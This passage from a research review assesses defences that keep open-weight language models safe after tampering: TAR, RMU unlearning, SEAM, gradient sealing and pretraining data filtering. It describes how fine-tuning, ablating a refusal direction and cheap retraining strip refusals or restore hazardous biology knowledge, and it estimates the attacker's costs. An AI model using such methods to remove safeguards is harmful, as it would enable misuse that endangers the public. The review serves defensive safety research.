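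Other small changes had similar effects. When Qi and colleagues replaced the defenders' own training program with a widely used public one, the attacks succeeded more consistently. They also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the first few steps produced huge adjustments, which seem to have damaged the model. TAR was much less resistant to attacks that avoided this early instability, so the defence may have relied on a weakness in the attacks its developers happened to try.

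Some of the knowledge was accessible without any attack. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology in the standard letter-choice format. When Qi and colleagues presented the same questions as a chat and had people or another model read the full answers, the model scored over 45%. A later version of TAR fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

In the most telling experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on texts without any dangerous content, taken from the set that TAR was supposed to leave alone, and most of its score on WMDP biology came back. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples also restored most of the representation-noising model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Since the new data could not have taught the models what they were supposed to have lost, the knowledge must largely have been in the weights already,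 as Jain and colleagues' account would predict. This supports the capability-transfer view more directly than a successful attack with dangerous data, which might simply have taught the material again.

Tamirisa and colleagues corrected their paper in response. They found that the texts meant to preserve ordinary ability had included a good deal of material on the dangerous subject, which explained the chat problem. They also found that a bug in a public software library had caused their test attacks to reuse data orderings from training. After fixing both, they confirmed that results varied at 1,000 steps but reported consistent resistance up to 500. In the first version of the paper, they had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

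### A common test for many models

Qi and colleagues examined only two defences. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so that researchers could compare many under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models, mostly with up to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with defences that other groups had added and published. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack, about 7,500 runs in all. From each set of 40, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because, without it, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but had lost most of their abilities.

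Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The published TAR model did best of the five with added defences, and its highest harmfulness score was 0.12 below the undefended version's. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. A less capable model is also less useful to an attacker, so it is hard to credit the whole improvement to the safeguard.

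Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to each of three models. Four defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others ruined the Llama models' general knowledge and still left them highly harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

TamperBench measures whether a model complies and how good its answers look, so it mostly measures propensity. It doesn't show that the answers would help anyone do harm, and it doesn't cover models that developers kept from learning dangerous material. Within those limits, it is the best evidence so far that current methods for making refusals durable don't work against a determined attacker. Preliminary runs on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

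### Tampering without training

These defences prepare a model for fine-tuning, but a holder can also use methods that involve no training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two of them in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. One edits out the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, and the other supplies the beginning of the model's answer. They tried both on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with TAR and with SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities.

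On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, editing out the signal raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for the SEAM model and from 5% to 26% for the TAR model. On AdvBench, another such collection, the share rose from 0% to 96% for SEAM and from 4% to 62% for TAR. Supplying the beginning of the answer had a much smaller effect.

Kuo and colleagues got the high figures by making 96 edited versions of each model and counting a request as successful if any version gave a harmful answer, which is generous to the attacker. With a single version, chosen in advance on separate requests, the SEAM model gave harmful answers to 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench ones. For TAR the figures were 6% and 30%. They also trained their own TAR models with 4 to 16 simulated attack steps, far fewer than the 64 in the original, and two of their tables give different figures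 for TAR on a third collection of requests, 33% and 77%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against SEAM but weaker evidence against TAR.

A defence can make one route expensive and leave a cheaper one open. In the cost measure, s is the cost of the cheapest way to strip the refusals, so making fine-tuning ten times harder does not raise s if the attacker would have edited the weights anyway. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance. Kuo and colleagues also trained models against simulated edits, which cut the success of both methods by 10 to 20%. As with TAR, training against an attack gave some protection against that attack.

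### The cost in training steps, and a limit in theory

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured resistance by how many training steps an attacker needs. They retrained protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B at five different settings until the models scored above 60% on WMDP biology. At the best setting for the attacker, the unprotected model took about 10 steps, while the model protected by circuit breaking took 23, representation noising 30 and TAR 66. Rosati had also led the earlier work on representation noising.

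TAR thus increased the attacker's work more than sixfold, but the attack had taken almost no work to begin with. It also still took far fewer than the 500 steps for which Tamirisa and colleagues still claim consistent resistance, though on a slightly newer Llama model. Hossain and colleagues, citing Casper and colleagues, describe a similar gap across the field. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers find that the best defences last several hundred.

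Rosati and colleagues then asked whether a developer could slow training by any amount she liked. The answer depends on the shape of the loss, which one can picture as a landscape where the attacker walks downhill. For a simple bowl-shaped landscape, the best method that uses only the slope underfoot comes with a guarantee of arriving once the number of steps T satisfies

T ≥ √(2β‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

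where θ₀ is the attacker's starting point, θ* the weights he wants, ε the remaining error he will accept, and β a limit on how sharply the landscape curves. Real models have messier landscapes, but curvature affects those too. Where the ground curves sharply, a long stride overshoots, so the attacker has to take shorter ones. If the curvature rises a hundredfold, the number of steps in the formula rises about tenfold.

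A developer could also try to increase the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ between the starting weights and the attacker's target. Rosati and colleagues consider this unpromising because a pretrained model is usually already close to what its next user wants. This is largely why changing a model costs so much less than training one. Filtering the pretraining data can be seen as an attempt to make the attacker start further away.

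The paper's own method, SpecDef, raises the curvature. It makes certain parts of the model stretch the numbers passing through them much more, and adds a layer that shrinks the numbers back. The model gives practically the same answers as before, and its scores on ordinary tests changed by no more than a point. Applying the method to ten layers of OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model takes less than 15 seconds. With a large enough stretch, every standard fine-tuning attack tested on a Llama model wrecked the model instead of restoring its biology knowledge.

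But the researchers also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. If M is the largest stretch in the model, an attacker who makes the model m times as deep can spread the stretching over the extra layers and reduce the largest one to

M^(1/m)

A stretch of a million would fall to ten in a model six times as deep. If the developer squared the stretch to a trillion, the attacker would only need to double that depth, to twelve times the original. Undoing the defence still costs the attacker money, because a much larger model is more expensive to work with. But the developer has to square the stretch each time to double that cost, and computers can represent numbers only up to a certain size.

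Rosati and colleagues argue that the limit applies to any defence that works by making harmful training slower. The proof depends on assumptions about how the network is built. It doesn't rule out tamper resistance, but it implies that researchers will need a different principle. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that lacks the knowledge, since faster training doesn't give the attacker anything to train on.

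### The defenders' case

Researchers who work on these safeguards rarely claim that they are unbreakable. Tamirisa and colleagues say that tamper resistance increases the initial resources adversaries need but can eventually be circumvented, so they present it as a supplement to other measures. From the start, they excluded attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since those attackers could train their own model. Showing that a safeguard failed therefore requires showing that it can be broken with few resources, not just that it can be broken. The re-tests mostly did this.

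The defenders can also reply that failed attempts don't prove such safeguards are impossible. Most of these experiments used small models and academic budgets. Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR on eight processors and found that simulating longer attacks during training made the resistance last longer, so a company with far more computing power might do better. They also showed that they could repair a known weakness. When they added a type of attack that had previously succeeded to the training, the biology score after such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. However, a developer can make repairs like this only before release.

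Qi and colleagues credited the defenders with early progress and said that the methods might improve. They mainly objected to claims that went beyond the tests. They pointed to the ratings on safes, which specify the burglar's tools and how many minutes the safe resists them. A safeguard could come with a similar statement of which attacks it survived and for how long.

Modest protection can still be useful against accidents. Hossain and colleagues also ran a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, which is roughly what might happen if an honest user's dataset contained some bad material. On one model, a defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence did almost nothing against the full attack. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", where nobody is trying to remove the safeguard, from a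 "security regime", where somebody is. They recommend methods such as theirs, which slow harmful fine-tuning, only for the safety regime. Tamirisa and colleagues add that developers have a legal motive for such safeguards, since a developer whose model is trivially easy to turn to harmful ends may be failing in a duty to take reasonable care.

None of this conflicts with the capability-transfer view, since a default that survives ordinary use is simply a better default.

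### What would count against the view

If the view is right, somebody will be able to recover any dangerous ability in the weights for much less than it would cost to get elsewhere. A counterexample would have to be a model that has the ability but whose safeguard skilled outsiders cannot remove for less than C₀, the cost of reaching the same performance without the weights.

It is hard to show that the ability is still in the weights. If outsiders fail to recover it, the safeguard may have destroyed it. That would be good for safety but consistent with the view, because there would be no ability left to transfer. The developer could show that the ability remains by building in a secret key that restores it and demonstrating that the key works. Anyone could then copy the model, but only the developer could use the ability, as with an encrypted file.

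The outsiders should also know how the safeguard works, choose their own methods (including those without training), repeat each one several times and report the best result rather than the average. Their altered model should keep its general abilities. Ideally, the test would use a model capable enough to be worth attacking, because few people have much reason to work for months on one with 8 billion parameters. A widely downloaded model that nobody had managed to alter after a year would be better evidence than any laboratory test.

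Less dramatic results could weaken the view without refuting it. A safeguard that cost $100,000 to remove, for example, would probably delay the first shared copy. TAR's 66 steps are negligible by that standard. A slightly longer encryption key multiplies the work of guessing it, and a proof that model safeguards can be strengthened in a comparable way would give developers something close to a real security boundary. Rosati and colleagues' theorem is evidence against such a guarantee for defences that work by slowing training.

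## Experiments on removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights so that nobody can recover it by tampering. But a model can score low on tests of that knowledge whether the knowledge has been deleted or only hidden. Under the capability-transfer view, only deletion counts, because it raises *a* in the cost measure, the cost of supplying what the model lacks. Hiding the knowledge raises only *s*, the cost of stripping safeguards, which has been small in most experiments.

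*K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, divides methods into those that change the weights and those that leave them unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for instance by altering the prompt. Only the weight-changing methods matter for a released model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention. *K-Bench* also points out that the weight-changing methods rest on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions are a good enough sign of what knowledge remains in the model.

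### What deletion would mean

The usual ideal is a model that nobody could tell apart from one that never saw the material. Suppose a developer trains on a dataset D and later wants the model to forget a part of it, F. Training involves some randomness, so the same data can produce slightly different weights each time. An unlearning procedure U is perfect if

U(Train(D)) has the same distribution as Train(D without F)

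The developer could reach this ideal by retraining from scratch without F, but that means paying for pretraining twice. Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result without the second run. Someone who had the documents could still teach the ideal model F, but it would take as much work as teaching any other model that had never seen them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for single facts. One of their examples is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Imagine that the true answer had been 1949 and the developer had trained and unlearned in the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Writing θ for the weights before unlearning and Y for the answer, the condition is

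I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could realistically guess. Anyone with a rough idea of the organisation can rule out 1648, but not 1949.

This standard is stricter than requiring a low test score. A model that always chose the wrong one of the two years would score zero, but anyone who knew how its developer had trained it could work out the right year from its answer.

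### How RMU works

The method that other researchers have tested most is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark. The developer fine-tunes the model on two collections of text, one about the hazardous subject (D_forget) and one about other things (D_retain). The forum post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* sets out the two losses:

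L_forget = ‖a′(x) − c·u‖², for texts x from D_forget

L_retain = ‖a′(x) − a(x)‖², for texts x from D_retain

Here a(x) is the list of activations that a text x produces at one chosen layer of the original model, and a′(x) is the same list in the model under training. The developer picks the direction u at random before training and keeps it fixed, and c is a large number. The total loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the balance between the two terms. L_forget makes every hazardous text produce roughly the same large, meaningless pattern, so that later layers receive no useful information about the text. L_retain keeps the processing of other texts as it was. TAR's initial safeguard relies on a similar idea.

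In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues used a more elaborate direction. They compared the model's activations when a prompt told it that it was a novice in the subject with its activations when told it was an expert, then pushed its activations on hazardous texts towards the novice side. RMU uses a random direction instead, so it isn't designed to imitate ignorance.

The first version appeared to work. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while general knowledge on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Three earlier unlearning methods left the biology score at 45% or higher and did more damage to general knowledge. The first version's losses in general knowledge were mostly in related subjects. The model kept most of its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology, which a medical student would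 want for legitimate reasons.

Li and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that the knowledge was gone. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer off the model's activations, and these did little better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts on Yi-34B, a larger model, using only one question from each subject. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the ordinary version, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

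Neither test changed the weights. Li and colleagues had presented unlearning as promising for providers of closed models, who mostly have to worry about prompts and could serve the unlearned version to the public and the full version to approved researchers.

*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that models treated with RMU or its variants can misbehave when an otherwise ordinary question contains a single word from the forgotten subject, much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. Because they react to the word, these models evidently still recognise the subject. But recognising a subject requires far less than knowing its details, so this doesn't show whether the details survive.

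### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

An obvious check is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the forgotten material and see how fast its score recovers. The result is ambiguous because the fine-tuning may have taught the material again, and nobody can say in advance how many training steps would distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning.

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the facts. One of their datasets contains multiple-choice questions about the years in which major twentieth-century events happened, divided into five groups of 157. They apply unlearning to all five groups, then retrain the model on four of them (T) and test it on the fifth (V).

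Suppose the model is retrained on the fact that a certain treaty dates from 1921, then tested on the year of an unrelated strike. Guessing gets 25% of such questions right on average, and the retraining questions don't help because the year of the strike can't be inferred from the year of the treaty. Accuracy substantially above 25% must therefore come from information that was still in the weights after unlearning. The retrained model is computed only from the unlearned weights, the set T and some randomness, so it can't contain information about V that was in none of them.

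Retraining on T can bring V back if unlearning has taught the model something like a habit of not answering questions of this kind, because practice at answering some of them breaks the habit for the rest.

This reasoning depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger checked their independence using random names paired with random birth years. They took a model that had never learned any of these pairings, retrained it on part of the list, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

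They also checked that the test detects hidden knowledge when it is known to be present. They taught a model invented birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, although the first half still held what it had learned. Retraining on some of those birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

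### What the test found

Deeb and Roger tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, trains the model to find the forgotten texts improbable while continuing ordinary training on other texts. The third trains the model on wrong answers. In the main comparison they counted only settings that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. Their measure is

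recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method. This held for the historical dates, general-knowledge subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger had removed overlapping questions. They also tried the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

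The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the attacker recovered because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the retrained model scored 61.6%. Corrected for guessing, those scores would be 60% and about 49%, which lowers the recovery rate to 81%. Each score also has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Neither the guessing nor the margin of error changes the conclusion that most of the information had stayed in the weights.

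Stronger unlearning didn't help much. For the historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to keep had dropped to 25%, but retraining still restored a high score on the dates. The need to keep the model useful therefore doesn't fully explain why the methods failed.

The exception was knowledge that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. For the random birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model answered nearly all of these questions correctly, those rates are close to the 31.2% of a model that had never learned the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that the cause is the shallowness of fine-tuning that Jain and colleagues described, but they tested only one dataset of this kind. Many researchers teach a model invented facts and then show that their method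 removes them, which may be weak evidence that the method can remove what a model learned in pretraining.

The test can prove that information remains in a model, but not that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also works only for separate facts, because a skill such as programming is hard to split into parts that share nothing.

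### How quickly suppressed knowledge returns

In *An adversarial perspective on machine unlearning for AI safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues asked whether unlearning is fundamentally different from ordinary refusal training. They compared two unlearning methods, including RMU, with training a model to refuse questions on the same subjects. Fine-tuning the RMU model on only ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject recovered most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. As in Qi and colleagues' experiment with harmless texts on TAR, the new data could not have supplied that knowledge. Łucki and colleagues also found that jailbreaks previously reported as ineffective against unlearned models could work after careful adjustment.

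Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tested eight methods for removing dangerous knowledge, including RMU, TAR and representation noising, against eleven kinds of attack. Fine-tuning could undo even the best methods within 16 steps. Rosati and colleagues later needed 66 steps against TAR, but step counts from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the step size, the data and the score that counts as success.

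Removed knowledge can sometimes be recovered without further training. In the forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, removing one direction from the models' activations substantially raised the WMDP biology score of an RMU model. It also closed 64% of the gap for another method, NPO, which teaches a model to disprefer the forgotten answers. General knowledge stayed level, and removing random directions had no significant effect, so the improvement was probably due to the particular direction. Two other unlearning methods showed no confirmed recovery, which may mean that they had deleted more or that the experimenter was looking in the wrong place.

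### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Casper and colleagues cite earlier evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. One response is to train a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues first unlearn the material in the usual way, then use distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. The second model starts from random weights and learns only from those outputs, so it can't acquire the forgotten material if they no longer reveal it.

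Lee and colleagues motivated this with an experiment on ordinary unlearning under ideal conditions. They took a model trained on the unwanted material and trained it further to match the outputs of a model that had never been trained on it. The two came to behave alike, but a few steps of fine-tuning restored the first model's knowledge. A randomly initialised model trained to match the same outputs did not have this weakness. Matching those outputs is therefore not enough to remove knowledge, at least when the starting weights come from a model trained on the unwanted material.

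A complete restart takes a lot of computation, so they also developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then repairs the model by distillation. More noise removes more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair longer. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

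UNDO takes less compute than starting over, but far more than RMU. If the same proportion held for OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, which took 2.1 million processor hours to train, UNDO would need another 1.3 to 1.7 million, but nobody has shown that the proportion would hold. Lee and colleagues reported improved resistance on WMDP, but their claim that UNDO matches perfect filtering rests on artificial tasks, such as forgetting one of two languages or some kinds of arithmetic. The models in those tests had at most a few hundred million parameters.

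Lee and colleagues ran all the attacks in the paper themselves. Outside attacks would be particularly useful because the method depends on the first model's outputs containing no trace of the forgotten material. In principle, the method has an advantage over TAR and RMU because it distills into random weights, so an attacker has no old weights to uncover. TAR and RMU leave the old weights largely in place and are meant to block access to them.

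### Making a subject hard to learn

These methods all target knowledge the model already has. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, also try to stop a released model from acquiring new knowledge on a forbidden subject. If this worked, it would raise a directly, even against a holder with good training data.

Their starting point is that two models can give identical answers and still learn at very different speeds. In a simplified version of their example, a model's output on the forbidden subject is w·h, where h is how strongly one part of the model responds to the subject and w is how much that response counts. If w is zero the output is zero, whatever h is. An attacker now trains the output towards 1 with step size η. After one step the output is

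η·h²

It has risen to η when h = 1, but only to η/100 when h = 0.1. Ordinary unlearning corresponds to setting w to zero and leaving h unchanged.

Gradient sealing tries to reduce the part that governs learning. Llama and Qwen models contain gates, units that let more or less of a signal through. The weights feeding a gate change during training in proportion to the slope of the gate's response, and that slope is almost flat when the gate's input is far below zero. The developer briefly trains a throwaway copy on a sample of the forbidden subject and notes which gates' inputs rise most. She then returns to the original model and adds a penalty

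L_seal = E[ max(0, z − τ)² ]

where z is the input to one of those gates on forbidden text and τ is a negative threshold. The penalty pushes z down until it reaches τ. Two further terms suppress answers on the subject and preserve ordinary ability.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on questions about fictitious authors that the models had not encountered before. The table shows how much of the answers, in percent, a model could complete correctly after an attacker had trained it for five rounds. The middle column shows the results when the developer prepared the defence with different questions about the same authors.

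| Model | No defence | Sealed, attacker has other questions | Sealed, attacker has the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

The last row is the most informative because it is the only one where the undefended model had learned most of the answers by then. Sealing did not protect that model when the attacker's questions differed from the developer's, which is the realistic case. When the questions were identical, sealing halved the score after five rounds, but within ten rounds the attacker could still get a usable model that completed 96% of the material.

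On WMDP biology, where the model does have the knowledge beforehand, the results look better. After 125 training steps, the sealed version of Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% and the undefended one 65.4%. But an RMU version scored 34.8% in the same test, which differs from the sealed version by about nine questions out of 1,273 in a single run. Deeb and Roger had already recovered most of the lost accuracy from an RMU version of the same model, so an attack that fails against RMU is too weak to show that the sealed version holds.

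The attacker's training also reopened the gates. In Qwen3.5-2B, sealing lowered the average slope on forbidden questions from 0.400 to 0.308, and ten rounds of attack raised it to 0.374, undoing about 72% of the change. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that protection depends on the developer's sample using the same pathways as the attacker's data. They tested only their own attacks. Since the method works by slowing harmful training, Rosati and colleagues' argument about the limits of such defences may well apply to it.

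### Removing information and controlling outputs

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues distinguish between removing information from a model's parameters and preventing the model from producing certain outputs, which people often treat as the same goal. Even with better methods, removing the information would not guarantee that the model stops producing those outputs, because a generative model can combine the information that remains into something that wasn't in its training data.

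A developer might, for example, remove every document about sourdough from a model's training data. If the model still understands flour, water and fermentation, it may work out a usable recipe, and it can follow one that a user pastes in. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove much of ordinary cookery and microbiology. RMU caused a similar problem in a real model when it damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology.

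How serious this is for dangerous subjects depends on how much a model could reconstruct. Exact experimental details are harder to derive from general principles than a bread recipe, so deleting them could still be worthwhile. Deeb and Roger's test cannot measure reconstruction, because they chose facts that nobody could infer from other facts. Even if a model passed it perfectly, its developer would need to test separately what the model could work out from its remaining knowledge, with and without documents to help it.

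## Experiments on filtering the pretraining data

Filtering the pretraining data should raise *a*, the cost of adding what a model lacks, because the model never reads the documents on the dangerous subject. How much it raises *a* depends on how thorough the filter is and how hard it is to teach the missing material afterwards.

Several developers say they filter their pretraining data for safety. In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues point out that none of these developers describes the method, the amount of text removed or the difference it made. Measuring that difference requires training the same model with and without the filter, which few outsiders can afford. The group did this at EleutherAI, a research organisation that publishes open models, together with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their contract for all the pretraining runs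 was $476,000.

### Building the filter

The filter targets the kind of biology that WMDP tests and has two stages. The first checks documents against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to propose terms from 15,231 research papers that WMDP's makers had marked as close to the dangerous subject, then to check each term for relevance. They kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in those papers and the rest in general biology. They then searched all 410 million pretraining documents for the terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.

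In the second stage, a classifier, which is a small model trained to sort documents, was applied to the documents the list had flagged. The researchers set it to err towards removal, so it rejected a document if any passage scored more than about a 1% chance of belonging to the target subject.

The strong filter uses only the list and discards every flagged document. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents in a final training phase, which used 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and instructions. The weak filter works the same way in the main phase but adds the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. In one test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

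Running both filtering stages throughout took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. Filtering may have taken a much larger share of processor time. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 processors, or some 2,900 processor-hours if all of them were busy, compared with 15,632 for training one model. That is still a modest amount of computing, and a developer can use the same filtered text for several models.

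### What the filtered models knew

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The models given filtered data trained on some of it twice to reach that total. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two stricter versions of the biology section of WMDP and on MMLU, along with the average across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

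| Filter | WMDP, robust multiple choice | WMDP, cloze | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze version, where a model cannot compare the options, and better than guessing on the multiple-choice version. Corrected for guessing, the unfiltered model knew 24% of the multiple-choice answers, the strongly filtered one 14% and the weakly filtered one 12%, so the filtered models had about half as much measured knowledge as the unfiltered one. The blog post describes the scores as near chance, which is accurate for the cloze version but overstates the filters' effect on the multiple-choice version. Some of the filtered models' remaining knowledge may come from shortcuts still in the questions, and some from ordinary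 biology, which the filter was meant to leave in and from which a model can work out certain answers. The two filtered models differ by only 12 of the 868 multiple-choice questions, too few to rank the filters.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The largest loss was under two points on MMLU, even though the strong filter removed about a twelfth of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. However, their models were fairly weak, since they trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard biology questions. A subtle loss might show up more clearly in a more capable model.

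The group also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with wrong information and mixed the results into the final phase of training. They expected scores to fall further, but on most tests they were more likely to rise. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the questions. *DETER* (2026) examines the related question of whether the documents that a filter would withhold can instead make a model harder to fine-tune on their subject.

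### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers from the collection on which WMDP's questions are based. They trained on these papers twice, which came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. The group counts this as resistance, even if a filtered model has learned a good deal. An unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, returned to its original level after a small part of this training.

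Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but circuit breaking soon failed under the same training. This comparison may be more informative than the long attack. Qi and colleagues had restored most of the TAR model's biology score by fine-tuning it on harmless text, which showed that the knowledge was still in its weights. The same kind of test produced no such recovery in the filtered models.

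Attacks on the filtered models' internal activations raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but had little effect on their cloze test scores, so the attacks may have taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made these attacks less effective.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the main finding. When they re-tested the published models, the filtered model's advantage vanished or reversed after changes that took little effort and did not alter the models' answers. In one comparison, the filtered and unfiltered models learned a set of biology questions equally well, reaching about 69%. On questions outside that set, the filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. Each figure is an average of three runs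 that differed by several points, so the remaining gap may not be real. The runs lasted only 293 steps, so they are better evidence of how quickly a filtered model begins to learn than of where it stands after 10,000 steps. They are still a good reason not to treat the original result as a guarantee.

Rosati and colleagues also show with a tiny model why missing information cannot guarantee slow learning. Suppose every input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model's output is w·x. A developer releases it with w = 0, so it outputs zero every time and its weights reveal nothing about the answers. The loss is

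½(w − 1)²

and its slope at w = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 takes w to 1, after which every answer is right.

The recovery is instant because a single rule covers every case and the model already reads the input the rule needs. No single rule covers unrelated facts, such as the dates in Deeb and Roger's test. A filter should therefore last longest when the missing material is many separate facts and an attacker has to find a source for each.

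### The price of putting the knowledge back

An attack of ten thousand steps is long for this field, but it costs very little. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one run cost about $50, assuming a price of $5 per processor-hour and that the 17 hours covered all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, the price would be $170.

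An attacker also needs something to train on. The cost of adding the knowledge therefore splits into

a = a_data + a_compute

More than $200,000 was spent on WMDP's datasets and questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to get good data. The $30,000 in the table is an assumed figure within that range.

| Where the training texts come from | Data | Computing | Total *a* |
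|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has already collected them | $0 | $50–170 | $50–170 |
| The attacker collects them for $30,000 | $30,000 | $50–170 | about $30,000 |
| The attacker spends as much as WMDP cost | $200,000 | $50–170 | about $200,000 |

If the attack needed ten times as many steps, the total would rise by about 5% at most in the middle row and by less than 1% in the last row. The main result, the number of steps a filtered model withstands, therefore has almost no effect on the price unless the data is free. The data was free in the experiment because the group used a collection that WMDP's makers share with researchers who register.

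The $200,000 could overstate or understate an attacker's costs. It covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, and it includes writing and checking thousands of exam questions that an attacker would not need. The papers already existed, so the work was in choosing them. But WMDP's material is a fairly harmless proxy, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that assembling genuinely hazardous data would take rarer expertise. They call data only a possible bottleneck, because nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to what a model learns from it. As a precaution, they did not publish the documents their filter had removed.

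The bottleneck also lasts only until somebody who has the data shares it, as with an altered copy of a model.

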